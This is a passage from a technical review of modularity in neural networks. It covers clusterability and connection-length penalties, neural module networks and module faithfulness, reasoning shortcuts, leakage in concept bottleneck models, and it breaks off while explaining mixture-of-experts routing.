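Rossigneux and Haroun used the same clusterability penalty as a baseline for their competing modules. They measured the mutual information between a photograph's class and the most active module. With four modules, on a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, it was 0.049 with the penalty and 0.036 in the ordinary network. On another set of 100 classes, it was 0.139 with the penalty and 0.114 without. The first difference is slightly larger than the standard deviation between training runs of the penalized network, and the second is smaller. With sixteen modules, the penalized network reached only 0.113, about 4% of the maximum.

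They also checked whether the same classes end up together when someone trains another network. With the penalty, two classes that shared a most-active module in a four-module network also shared one in a separately trained eight-module network 21.7% of the time, compared with 23.7% for random assignment. With competing modules, they did so 28.3% of the time, compared with 13.9% for random assignment. In the penalized network, the classes a cluster responds to most therefore seem to depend largely on chance in training, as one would expect from blocks whose boundaries have no relation to the data.

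The ablation results are the best evidence that the penalty did increase specialization. Removing a cluster from the penalized network lowered accuracy by 21.9 percentage points more on the classes associated with that cluster than on the rest, about twice the gap in the ordinary network. In the next layer, the gap was 13.9 points, compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network.

Rossigneux and Haroun point out, however, that a few clusters were associated with most of the classes. The effective number of clusters that had classes of their own was 2.5 out of four in the first of these layers and 1.7 in the second, whereas it was at least 3.3 in the ordinary network. Such an imbalance can produce a gap without any specialization. Suppose removing cluster A causes a 40-point drop on every class, removing any other cluster causes a 10-point drop on every class, and A is the most active cluster for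 90 of the 100 classes. No cluster favours any class, but removing a class's associated cluster causes an average drop of 37 points, compared with 11 for removing one of the others, because the associated cluster is usually A.

This may not explain the whole gap, since it depends on how one averages the losses. The two measures also differ in that mutual information depends on which cluster is most active, while ablation depends on which cluster the network relies on. The evidence suggests that rewarding separate clusters does not reliably make them more specialized, though it may sometimes do so. The penalty had little effect on accuracy in these tests. The penalized network scored about one point lower than the ordinary one on the ImageNet subset and slightly higher on the other set.

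### Why circuits can shrink anyway

Each label needs fewer connections even though the clusters haven't divided the labels among themselves. This is possible because circuit size depends only on how many connections a label uses, and labels with small circuits can still share the same clusters instead of each using specialized ones.

Suppose that recognizing a ship requires eight of a layer's input units and eight of its output units. In a dense layer, each of these inputs may connect to each of these outputs, so the layer can contribute $8 \times 8 = 64$ weights to the circuit. Now suppose the layer is split into four clusters with no weights between them, and each cluster contains two of the eight inputs and two of the eight outputs. Each cluster then contributes $2 \times 2 = 4$ weights, for a total of 16. The circuit in this layer is a quarter of its former size, but it runs equally through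 all four clusters. If the circuits for trucks, deer and the other labels are spread out in the same way, every circuit shrinks but no cluster specializes.

Under perfect specialization, by contrast, all sixteen ship units are in one cluster and can all connect to one another, so the layer contributes 64 weights, as many as before clustering. With the number of units fixed, the arrangement easiest for a person to describe therefore saves no connections. Real training may change how many units a label uses, so the example doesn't establish what happened in the CIFAR-10 network, but it does show that a smaller circuit is not evidence for a specialized cluster.

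The design of that network also puts little pressure on the clusters to specialize. The clustered layer has 4,096 weights, about 1.5% of the network's total. The layer before it can send information from any part of the photograph to any cluster, and the layer after it can combine the outputs of all the clusters. The blocks restrict only the step in between, and the network's nearly unchanged accuracy suggests that this restriction did little to hinder it. The penalty does not limit what each cluster receives, and Béna and Goodman's modules likewise specialized much less when both of them received both digits.

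The number of nearly independent directions in a layer of $n$ units can grow exponentially with $n$, and researchers often look for features among these directions. Golechha and colleagues use this to give a theoretical reason to expect simpler models. They argue that, ignoring constants, dividing the layer into clusters of sizes $n_1, \dots, n_k$ reduces the number of directions from $e^{n_1 + \cdots + n_k}$ to $e^{n_1} + \cdots + e^{n_k}$, which is far smaller. However, the second expression counts only directions within a single cluster. If the next layer takes input from all the clusters, a feature can still be a combination of activity in several of them, as "animal" was in the four-class network, and a search restricted to one cluster at a time would miss it.

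A separate test is needed to show whether small circuits belong to particular tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) proposes one for language models, which compares how much performance on a task drops when its own circuit is ablated and when other tasks' circuits are ablated. If the two drops are about equal, the circuit is not specific to the task, however important it is. The paper also measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two 16-weight circuits with 12 weights in common overlap by $12/20 = 0.6$, while two 64-weight circuits with none in common have zero overlap, so the smaller circuits are less specialized.

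In a last experiment, Golechha and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 113. With the clusterability reward, it solved the task completely while every part of the model reached a $C$ of essentially 1. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that an ordinary network does this by representing the numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combining them with trigonometric identities. The clustered model's representations of the numbers had nearly the same pattern of frequencies, so Golechha and colleagues infer that it learned the same algorithm. The pattern shows only how the numbers enter the model, not how the clusters share the later work. But if the inference is right, cutting the model into completely separate blocks left fewer connections to search through but did not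 produce an algorithm whose steps are easier to describe.

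## A penalty on connection length and the modules it makes visible

In *Seeing Is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) used a penalty that does not set the groups in advance, unlike the later work of Golechha and colleagues, which rewarded preset clusters. Their method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training, gives every unit a position in space and penalizes each connection in proportion to its length. Units that exchange a lot of information therefore incur a smaller penalty if they sit close together, anywhere in that space.

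The idea comes from biology, where long nerve fibres use energy and space. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved simulated networks and found that they became significantly more modular when selection favoured short connections as well as good performance. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, the network had to detect whether there were objects on both sides of an eight-pixel "retina", a task that splits naturally into checking each side and then combining the results. Liu and colleagues replaced evolution with gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps, and tried tasks with and without such a split.

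### Charging for length

The units of a layer sit at equal intervals along a line of width $A$, and successive layers are a distance $y_*$ apart. The connection from unit $j$ in one layer to unit $k$ in the next has length

$$d_{ijk} = |x_{i-1,j} - x_{i,k}| + y_*$$

where $i$ numbers the layers and $x$ is a unit's position on its line. Training then minimizes

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\left(\sum_{ijk} d_{ijk}\,|w_{ijk}| + y_*\sum_{ij}|b_{ij}|\right)$$

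Here $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction loss, $w$ are the weights, $b$ are the constants that units add to their sums, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In one set of experiments, $A$ was 2 and $y_*$ was 0.1. A connection straight to the next layer then has length 0.1, and one from edge to edge has length nearly 2.1, so the penalty on the same weight is about twenty times larger. If $A$ is 0, all connections are equally long and the penalty reduces to the ordinary L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them towards zero. Comparing results under the two penalties shows the effect of penalizing length as well as encouraging sparsity.

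Gradient descent alone can leave a unit far from the units it connects to, because moving it would mean weakening useful connections before their replacements exist. The method therefore also swaps units every 200 training steps. It ranks the units in each layer by the total absolute weight of their connections and takes the top few. It tries exchanging each of these with every other unit in the layer, and makes the exchange that lowers the length penalty most, if any does. A swap doesn't change the network's output or its $Q$, but it changes where the two units appear in a drawing of the network and how heavily later training penalizes their connections.

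### Formulas that come apart

Liu and colleagues first trained networks to reproduce formulas with a known structure. One network had two outputs, $x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1+x_3)^3$, which share no inputs. It split into two parallel modules, one for each output. A second network had three outputs, $x_1^2$, $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2$, and one of its layers kept only three active units, one for each square. A third computed the distance $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(x_3-x_4)^2}$. Its wiring narrowed to a single unit, whose activation closely followed the quantity under the root.

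The measured modularity rose on these formulas and on the other tasks, averaged over five training runs:

| Task | $Q$, no penalty | $Q$, L1 penalty | $Q$, length penalty and swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | 0.207 | 0.512 | 0.581 |
| Shared squares | 0.151 | 0.456 | 0.543 |
| Distance | 0.145 | 0.328 | 0.392 |
| Modular addition | 0.194 | 0.435 | 0.535 |
| Combining permutations | 0.129 | 0.371 | 0.634 |
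| Handwritten digits | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.238 |

On the three formulas, the L1 penalty alone accounts for 74–82% of the increase. This is less surprising if the grouping is chosen after training, because very sparse networks are easy to divide. For example, ten connections that share no units have a $Q$ of 0.9 when each connected pair forms its own group, no matter which units are connected. Liu and colleagues say that separating the effects of sparsity and modularity needs further work.

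A follow-up paper, *Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023), shows more clearly what penalizing length adds. The researchers trained recurrent networks on 20 small cognitive tasks built from shared sub-tasks, then grouped the units by how much their activity varied in each task. With an L1 penalty or no penalty, the members of a group were scattered about as widely as in randomly shuffled networks. With the length penalty, they were close together far more often than random shuffling could plausibly explain. So groups of units with similar activity can exist without being visible, and the length penalty makes them visible by placing their members near each other.

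The wiring of the two-formula network shows what each module is for. No path leads from $x_1$ or $x_3$ to the first output, so the module that produces it can use only $x_2$ and $x_4$. The reader gets the meaning from the names of the inputs and outputs. The wiring of the four-class network did not show what its modules were for, because both received the whole photograph.

Even here, the picture doesn't show what happens inside a module. The single unit in the distance network could have carried the distance, its square, or anything else from which the distance follows, and Liu and colleagues had to plot its activations to find out. In an appendix to the preprint, Liu and colleagues worked out by algebra how the first network squares a number:

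$$x^2 \approx -1.33x + 1.84\,\sigma(1.53x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

At $x=1$ this gives 0.98 and at $x=-1$ it gives 0.83. Few people would recognize that those three weights compute a square. The simpler wiring also raised the prediction loss by about 40% on the first formula and to roughly seven and eleven times its former value on the other two, though the loss remained small.

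### Three modules that vote

Modular addition, which Golechha and colleagues also used, has no such parts. The task is to add two numbers and take the remainder after division, here with numbers from 0 to 58 and a divisor of 59. The network represented each number as an embedding of 32 learned values and computed the result using two hidden layers. After training with the length penalty, the wiring formed three parallel modules, A, B and C, each starting from its own few embedding units.

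Many sums need more than one module, although the picture might suggest that each module handles its own share. When Liu and colleagues removed the modules one at a time, accuracy fell from 100% to 15.25% without A, 29.33% without B and 33.67% without C. These losses add up to about 222 percentage points, but they could add up to at most 100 if every sum depended on just one module. Liu and colleagues concluded that the modules vote on the answer, which they had not expected.

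It can't be a simple majority vote among three reliable voters, since removing one would leave two that agree. The embeddings suggest something else. Modules A and B arrange the numbers in circles, and C arranges them in a three-dimensional bow tie. On a circle, a network can add numbers by adding angles. If each step from one number to the next turns through $k$ fifty-ninths of a full circle, a module can score each candidate answer $c$ by

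$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{59}\right)$$

Each voter gives the right answer a score of 1, but some wrong answers score nearly as high. The voter with $k=1$ gives 0.994 to a candidate that is off by one. The voter with $k=17$ gives that candidate only −0.24, but it gives 0.994 to a candidate that is off by seven, because $17\times7$ is one more than twice 59. Adding the two voters' scores gives 2 for the right answer, 0.76 for the candidate that is off by one and 1.73 for the candidate that is off by seven. The sum therefore separates the right answer from both candidates, while each voter alone barely separates it from one of them.

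He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, later gave a full account of this kind of solution. They trained a network with 512 hidden units on the same task, with no length penalty and a divisor of 23. Each hidden unit settled on a single frequency $k$. The unit's contribution to each candidate's score contains the cosine above plus unwanted terms that depend on where its wave starts. Most of the unwanted terms cancel across many units with different starting points. He, Wang and colleagues proved that in an idealized network that uses all frequencies equally, the total has its highest peak at the right answer and false peaks half as large at twice each input number.

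Voting therefore doesn't require modular wiring. It comes from how these networks solve the task, and the length penalty presumably only grouped the voters into three visible modules. One short description, "scores every answer by its angle", may fit all three modules, but the picture doesn't show this, and the description doesn't give each module a different sub-task.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the training from other starting weights and usually got an odd number of modules, which they took as support for majority voting. This support is weak because an odd number helps avoid ties between whole votes, but graded scores rarely tie. Adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights noticeably changed the connections near the output, although the modules mostly stayed where they were.

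The permutation task is a better warning against reading too much into a diagram. The network had to combine two reorderings of four objects, and it kept exactly nine active embedding units. Each reordering can be represented as a three-by-three table of numbers, which also has nine entries. One unit had a clear meaning, +1 for reorderings that take an even number of exchanges and −1 for the rest. But the best linear transformation Liu and colleagues found from the nine table entries to the nine units left 56% of the embeddings' squared size unexplained, so the units were not simply a linear recoding of the table.

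### Handwritten digits

For images, Liu and colleagues arranged each layer as a flat sheet and stacked the sheets. Accuracy on handwritten digits barely changed, at 98.2% compared with 98.5%. Training removed connections to the edge pixels, which are always blank. The swaps moved the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other, probably because the digits look alike.

The rest was harder to interpret. The 38 strongest patterns in the first layer were more complex than edges, but Liu and colleagues did not identify a module for any particular digit or stroke. Most weights in the middle layer appeared to be negative, and most in the last layer positive. Liu and colleagues suggested that the network recognizes digits partly by the patterns an image lacks, but they could not explain why the signs were unbalanced. One passage in the preprint's appendix gives the opposite signs for the two layers.

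Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for a circle-detecting circuit in networks trained with a penalty on connection length. The procedure copied activations, one unit at a time, from a network's run on an 8 into the same network's run on a 3, and kept the units that moved the output most towards the result for the 8. The circuit in the length-penalized network had a sparsity of 0.986 and told 3s from 8s with 97.0% accuracy, compared with 0.955 and 96.1% for the circuit in the network trained with L1 alone.

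The circuit is smaller and slightly better, but calling it a "circle detector" goes beyond the evidence. A circuit that distinguishes 8 from 3, or 6 from 5 in Nainani's other pair, might rely on any stroke that differs between the two digits. Testing it on 0 and 9 would help show whether it detects circles. Nainani also warns that compressing a network into fewer units could make those units polysemantic.

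### Modules that steer an agent

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) extended the method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agents moved through small grids, where they had to either reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles or reach the correct one of two keys. The networks received the positions of objects relative to the agent and chose a direction to move.

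They changed the penalty on a connection to $\log((d-d_s)|w|+1)$, where $d_s$ is a constant that adjusts how much length matters. The logarithm penalizes one large weight less than two weights half its size, which encourages sparsity more strongly than L1 does. After training with this penalty and with swaps, they deleted the smallest weights and trained the remaining ones without the penalty.

To find the modules automatically rather than by eye, Soligo and colleagues started with the Louvain algorithm, which moves units between groups to increase $Q$. On layered networks it split modules that were obvious in the picture, partly because units connect only to adjacent layers and partly because an input with many connections tends to form its own group. A high $Q$ therefore did not guarantee a useful grouping.

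The modified algorithm sets the inputs aside, finds groups among the remaining units, and then attaches each input to the group it connects to most strongly. It then merges neighbouring groups as long as the sum of two scores rises. The first score is isolation, the share of a module's connection weight that stays inside it. The second is agreement with a separate grouping of the units by how their activations correlate, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. At one fairly strong penalty setting, agreement averaged 0.80, compared with 0.39 for the standard algorithm. Some of this gain arises because the merging step selects for agreement. Since that step uses activations, the method no longer finds modules from the wiring alone.

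To characterize the modules, Soligo and colleagues set all of a module's parameters to −50, which was meant to disable it, and recorded 10,000 episodes. In a three-dimensional obstacle task, the agent's moves were distributed as follows:

| Module disabled | Up or down | Left or right | Forward or backward | Episodes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 43% | 36% | 77% |
| 0 | 41% | 53% | 6% | 40% |
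| 1 | 23% | 6% | 71% | 45% |
| 2 | 6% | 23% | 71% | 53% |

Each module controls one axis, which is a human-meaningful job, and this description correctly predicts which moves become rare when a module is forced to a large negative value. But this test mostly confirms the wiring. If a module connects only to the "up" and "down" outputs, forcing it to that value will suppress those moves whatever it computes.

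Reversing the signs of a module's parameters is more informative because it leaves the module active. In one key-finding agent, up and down moves ended in success 37 times as often as in failure before the reversal. Afterward, they ended in failure 103 times as often as in success, so the module seems to determine which way the agent moves along its axis, not just whether it moves along it.

Soligo and colleagues also report that disabling a module did not raise the share of moves that ended in failure, and infer that the other modules could still make sound decisions. But with module 0 disabled, about 96% of the remaining moves ended in neither success nor failure, so the agent may just have wandered more. At the penalty strength where modules emerged, success rates fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the key task.

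### Does the task need independent parts?

The clearest successes are on tasks with nearly independent parts, each with its own named inputs and outputs. For example, an agent can decide how to move left or right mostly from horizontal positions. When the parts of a task share information, the modules share it too. In the key-finding agents, both modules always used the input that identifies the correct key.

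Most of the other cases fit this condition. In the video game Pong, where the paddle moves along a single axis, Soligo and colleagues found one module. The sparse wiring was still useful because it revealed a strong connection to the opponent's position. That connection would make the agent unreliable against an opponent that played differently. In modular addition, every answer depends on both numbers, and the visible modules had no sub-tasks of their own. Digits share strokes, and the digit network had the lowest $Q$ in the table.

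The distance formula shows that modules can become visible without being fully independent, since all its parts feed one output. But it isn't always enough for the parts to pass on only a little information. *KAN 2.0* (2024) applied the swap step to two tasks. The first had ten input bits and five outputs, each depending on its own pair of bits, and the modules became visible. The second had nine input bits and a single output, the majority of three smaller majorities, and the overall structure of an ordinary network remained unclear even after swapping. A network that learns a function for each connection showed the structure before any swaps, so the result also depends on the architecture.

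Training a network on independent functions isn't enough to produce modules either. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks to compute four unrelated functions, each with its own input. Ordinary training produced no modules, because a network can mix the inputs in its early layers and separate them again later. Penalizing the squared weights also failed, since mixing the inputs doesn't increase that penalty. Modules formed when the penalty multiplied each squared weight by the squared activity of the unit feeding it.

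Even then, the modules appeared only with enough training examples, and the number required grew exponentially with the number of functions. To learn that the first output does not depend on the second input, a network needs examples close enough together to compare. If ten examples cover the range of one input, covering four inputs equally well takes about 10,000. Qian and colleagues point out that if it were known in advance which input belonged to which output, the task could be split into four separate problems and would need only about as many examples as a single function.

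## Neural module networks: modules named after reasoning steps

For some tasks, people know roughly how to split up the work in advance. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, one can find the dogs, pick out the black ones, count both groups and compare the counts. A neural module network has a small network for each step, named after that step. Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced the design in 2016 to answer questions about images. The designer describes each module's job before training, so nobody has to look for a description afterwards, but the trained module may not match it.

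### From a sentence to a program

A parser turns the sentence into a program, here `equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`, and an executor then runs it from the inside out. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) studies image networks in which a separate network first proposes 36 boxes per image that may contain objects. The `find` module takes the word "dogs" and gives each box a probability. The `filter` module takes those probabilities and the word "black", and should keep only the black dogs. The program calls each module by name, unlike a mixture-of-experts model, in which a learned router chooses among unnamed parts.

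The modules may not divide the work strictly, even though `find` passes on only one number per box. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so modules can behave in any way that produces right answers. Each of these modules also receives features of the image and a representation of its word, which a language network computes from the whole sentence. The representation of "car" in "red car" may therefore already include "red". If `find[car]` learns to find only red cars, `filter[red]` has nothing left to do. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021), a review of such systems, describes the same risk for a module that should look to the left of an object but could also learn to select red things.

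### Scoring each step

Subramanian and colleagues defined module-wise faithfulness as how well each module has learned its intended operation, judged by whether its outputs are correct. Earlier researchers had mostly inspected a few examples. Subramanian's team gave the networks correct programs so that parsing mistakes would not count against the modules.

The visual task, NLVR2, gives the network two photographs and a sentence, and asks whether the sentence is true of them. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each step should return. A module selects a box by giving it a probability above 0.5, and the box matches a human one if their overlap is more than half the area they cover together. Precision $P$ is the share of selected boxes that match, and recall $R$ is the share of human boxes that some selected box matches. The score combines them:

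$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a picture has two dogs and `find` selects four boxes, only one of which matches a dog. Then $P = 0.25$, $R = 0.5$ and $F_1 = 0.33$.

The text task, DROP, asks questions about a paragraph, some of which require finding the largest number or comparing dates. Here a module spreads probability over the words of the paragraph, and annotators marked the correct stretches of text for each step of 215 questions. The score is

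$$I = -\sum_{i}\log \sum_{j \in s_i} p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability on word $j$ and $s_i$ is the $i$-th correct stretch. Lower is better. With one correct stretch, a module that puts half its probability there scores 0.69, and a module that puts a thousandth there scores 6.9.

### A right answer from wrong steps

In one visual example, the sentence is "All the dogs are black" and the picture shows two dogs, one of them black. If every module did what its name describes, `find` would return two dogs, `filter` would return one, and the answer would be False because the counts differ.

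A basic module network correctly answered False, but its `find` module missed one of the dogs. Subramanian and colleagues attribute this to `find` also doing the work of `filter`. But if `find` returned only the black dog and the later modules worked correctly, both counts would be one and the answer would be True. So at least one later module must also have failed, and the output of `filter` was indeed wrong. In another example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but `count` still returned the correct number, three.

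These were not isolated cases:

| Visual network | Accuracy | $F_1$, all steps | $F_1$, `find` | $F_1$, `relocate` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | – | – | – |
| Flexible `count` | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| `count` that only adds | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| `count` that allows for overlaps | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| … with words out of context | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
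| … with labelled practice | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| … with both | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Best possible with the proposed boxes | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The network with the flexible `count` was almost as accurate as an ordinary network without modules, but its modules scored only 0.11 for faithfulness. Someone who looked only at its accuracy and programs would have had no reason to doubt that each module performed the step it was named after.

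The size of the gap depends partly on how the scores are averaged. When Subramanian and colleagues averaged over individual uses of a module instead of over examples, the flexible network scored 0.39 and the best one 0.55. A low score can also mean that a module does its named job badly. In their error analysis, `find` scored 0.71 on dogs but 0.05 on safety pins, which are rare in the data. The score alone doesn't show whether a module is bad at finding safety pins or does something else.

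### Weaker modules and labelled steps

The flexible `count` combines the image features of the boxes, weighted by their probabilities, and passes the result through a small network. It can therefore learn to recognize objects itself, which leaves `find` with little useful feedback. One remedy is to make `count` too simple to do any other module's work. The simplest version only adds up the probabilities, so it returns two only when the probabilities from the earlier modules add up to two. This raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.28 but lowered accuracy by almost three points, partly because the same dog may be counted more than once when boxes overlap. A version with fewer than 300 parameters that learns to discount overlaps recovered some of the accuracy.

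Adding up probabilities still constrains only how many boxes `find` selects, not which ones. Two boxes around trees give the same total as two boxes around dogs, and only variety in the training examples discourages this mistake. Subramanian and colleagues therefore trained `find` and `filter` beforehand on another dataset with labelled boxes, and hid the rest of the sentence from each module. With both changes, faithfulness reached 0.47, and accuracy was 2.5 points below the flexible network's. The `relocate` module had no labels of its own, and its objects are small and hard to annotate. It did not improve on this measure, though it did under a different averaging method.

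Labels worked better on the text task. Simple rules extracted the numbers and dates that two modules should return, so nobody had to annotate them by hand. Training on these labels improved the overall faithfulness score, where lower is better, from 11.2 to 6.5, and the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Modules without labels also improved, such as `find`, which went from 13.7 to 7.6. The choice of modules also affected faithfulness. Without modules for sorting and comparing, the faithfulness score was 8.4, because `find` then had to pick out the longest touchdown instead of all touchdowns. In a version trained without example programs, removing a module that could answer directly from the text improved faithfulness from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

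On the text task, modules that did their named jobs worked better in new combinations. When Subramanian and colleagues trained networks on questions about maximums and tested them on minimums, labelled steps raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3. On the visual task, the network whose modules were least faithful to their names tended to generalize best. Berlot-Attwell describes another module network that failed on new combinations of familiar steps even when it received the correct programs, so its modules had probably learned to work only in the old combinations.

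Newer systems often use visual models pretrained for the jobs their modules are named after. In VisProg, a language model writes the program and pretrained models carry it out. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 examples from each of three datasets, in which most errors came from the visual models and very few from the programs. In one case, the program correctly sent the visual model a question about whether a laptop was made of plastic, and the model wrongly returned "no". A reader of the program can trace this error to the visual model failing at its named job.

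### When answers cannot settle the meaning

Subramanian and colleagues' networks might have needed only more data or better training. Later work on neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network recognizes named concepts and a fixed rule derives the answer from them, shows that sometimes no amount of data labelled only with answers is enough to teach the network the intended concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls it a reasoning shortcut when such a system gets the right answers using the wrong concepts.

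In their example, a network reads two handwritten digits and a rule adds them. Suppose the training set contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right. Adding more sums to the training set can solve this problem. If the same network reads both digits, 4 + 4 = 8 forces it to read 4 as 4, and then 4 + 5 = 9 forces it to read 5 as 5.

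Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Either one is enough to require a stop, so a network that confuses the two concepts with each other still always makes the right decision, and more examples won't expose the error. The error matters once the rule changes. If an emergency vehicle may pass a red light when no pedestrian is in the road, the network could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive at them.

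Labelling the concepts themselves resolves such ambiguities, sometimes with only a few labels. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that nine pairs of digits add up to 10, so the sum alone is not enough to identify the right pair. One labelled image of each digit is enough to identify it.

### What else a labelled unit carries

Concept bottleneck models go further by training on examples labeled for every concept. Each unit learns to predict a named concept, such as "black wings", and a second network uses those units to predict the answer, such as the species of a bird. This training makes each unit encode its concept, but the unit can also encode other information, which researchers call leakage.

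A single number can carry this extra information because it can take more than two values. Suppose the unit for "young" outputs 0.95 for young men, 0.85 for young women, 0.15 for older men and 0.05 for older women. With a cutoff of 0.5, the unit is always right about age, but the second network can also use the exact value to distinguish men from women. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a similar example of leakage, in which the unit for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team because that helps to predict "male".

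Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much these models can rely on information beyond their labelled concepts. On one set of images, they trained models to name an object's shape using concepts that reveal little about shape. An ordinary concept bottleneck model was still 99.9% accurate. When they added a strong penalty on the extra information, accuracy fell to 24.9%, although the model still recognized every concept perfectly. So most of its earlier success had come from information outside the labelled concepts. On bird species, where the concepts were more informative, the penalty reduced accuracy only from 77.6% to 73.5%.

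Concept accuracy therefore can't reveal leakage. A better test is to replace the units' values with the true concepts and see whether the answers hold up. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared two models that were both 100% accurate on concepts and answers. After the replacement, one did as well as a predictor trained on the true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. They also proposed a direct measure for each concept $i$:

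$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $I(\hat c_i, y)$ is the information the unit carries about the answer $y$, $I(c_i, y)$ is the information the true concept carries, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer. A positive score means the unit carries more information about the answer than the true concept does.

Giving the concept labels more weight in training reduced leakage, but not to zero. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed concepts that the task needed. Leakage also rose in 7 of 9 when the second network was too simple for the task, because the units then had to perform some of its computation. With `count`, by contrast, a simpler module made the earlier ones more faithful.

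### Is some leakage harmless?

Few real tasks come with a complete list of concepts, so a model that uses only the listed ones may be inaccurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is therefore necessary and can be benign. With only 22 concepts for the bird task, a model with 500 extra unlabelled units reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model designed not to leak. The two models recognized the concepts about equally well. Training also rewarded the leaky model for answering correctly when it received the true concepts. With this reward, an average of 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted units for each species were the same as in the non-leaky model, compared with 2.0 without it.

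This is good evidence that a model can use extra information and still rely on its labelled concepts, but correcting a concept can still do harm. Suppose a model that prices houses wrongly concludes that a house has no garage, while its unlabelled units have detected the garage and added its value. If a person corrects the concept, the model counts the garage twice. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm however close a model comes to meeting the proposed conditions for benign leakage. Rewarding good answers after every concept had been corrected did not reliably prevent harm from correcting only a few, which is what people would usually do. Adding a penalty whenever a further correction made the answer worse reduced this harm substantially.

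*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with labelled units for more than 33,000 named concepts. Its score for each possible output is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, concepts without names, and a remainder. On average, it came within about 10% of the benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In the paper's experiments, larger models relied more on concepts and less on the remainder. The sum shows how much each unit contributed to an output, but it would be just as exact if the unit for one concept also carried information about another.

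## Mixture-of-experts language models: what an expert specializes in

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model have no names, unlike the modules of a neural module network, and training determines both what they do and when they run. This is now the dominant design for large language models because it lets a model have many parameters while using only a fraction of them on each piece of text. Some researchers also hoped it would make models easier to understand, with one expert for mathematics and another for law, for example. Five studies in 2026 looked for such specialists, and their conclusions seem to contradict one another.

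### How routing works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer of an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with $E$ parallel ones, the experts, and adds a router that chooses among them. The router multiplies the model's current representation $x$ of the token by a learned matrix $W_r$, which gives a score $h_i$ for each expert $i$. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

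$$h(x) = W_r x, \qquad g_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{E} e^{h_j(x)}}$$

Only the $k$ experts with the largest weights process the token. The layer adds up their outputs $E_i(x)$, each multiplied by its weight:

$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts, which get scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their weights are then 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If $k = 2$, the first two experts process the token and the other two do not run. (Some models rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1 again.)

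The router chooses experts separately for each token in each layer. Two open models each appear in four of the five studies. OLMoE-1B-7B uses 8 of 64 experts per token in each layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128. Both have dense weights and are sparse only in how few experts run for each token.

Without further guidance, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest get too little training to become useful. Designers therefore usually add a balancing loss. The version that Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, use for an image model amounts to

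$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = \sum_{i=1}^{E}\left(\bar p_i - \frac{1}{E}\right)^2$$

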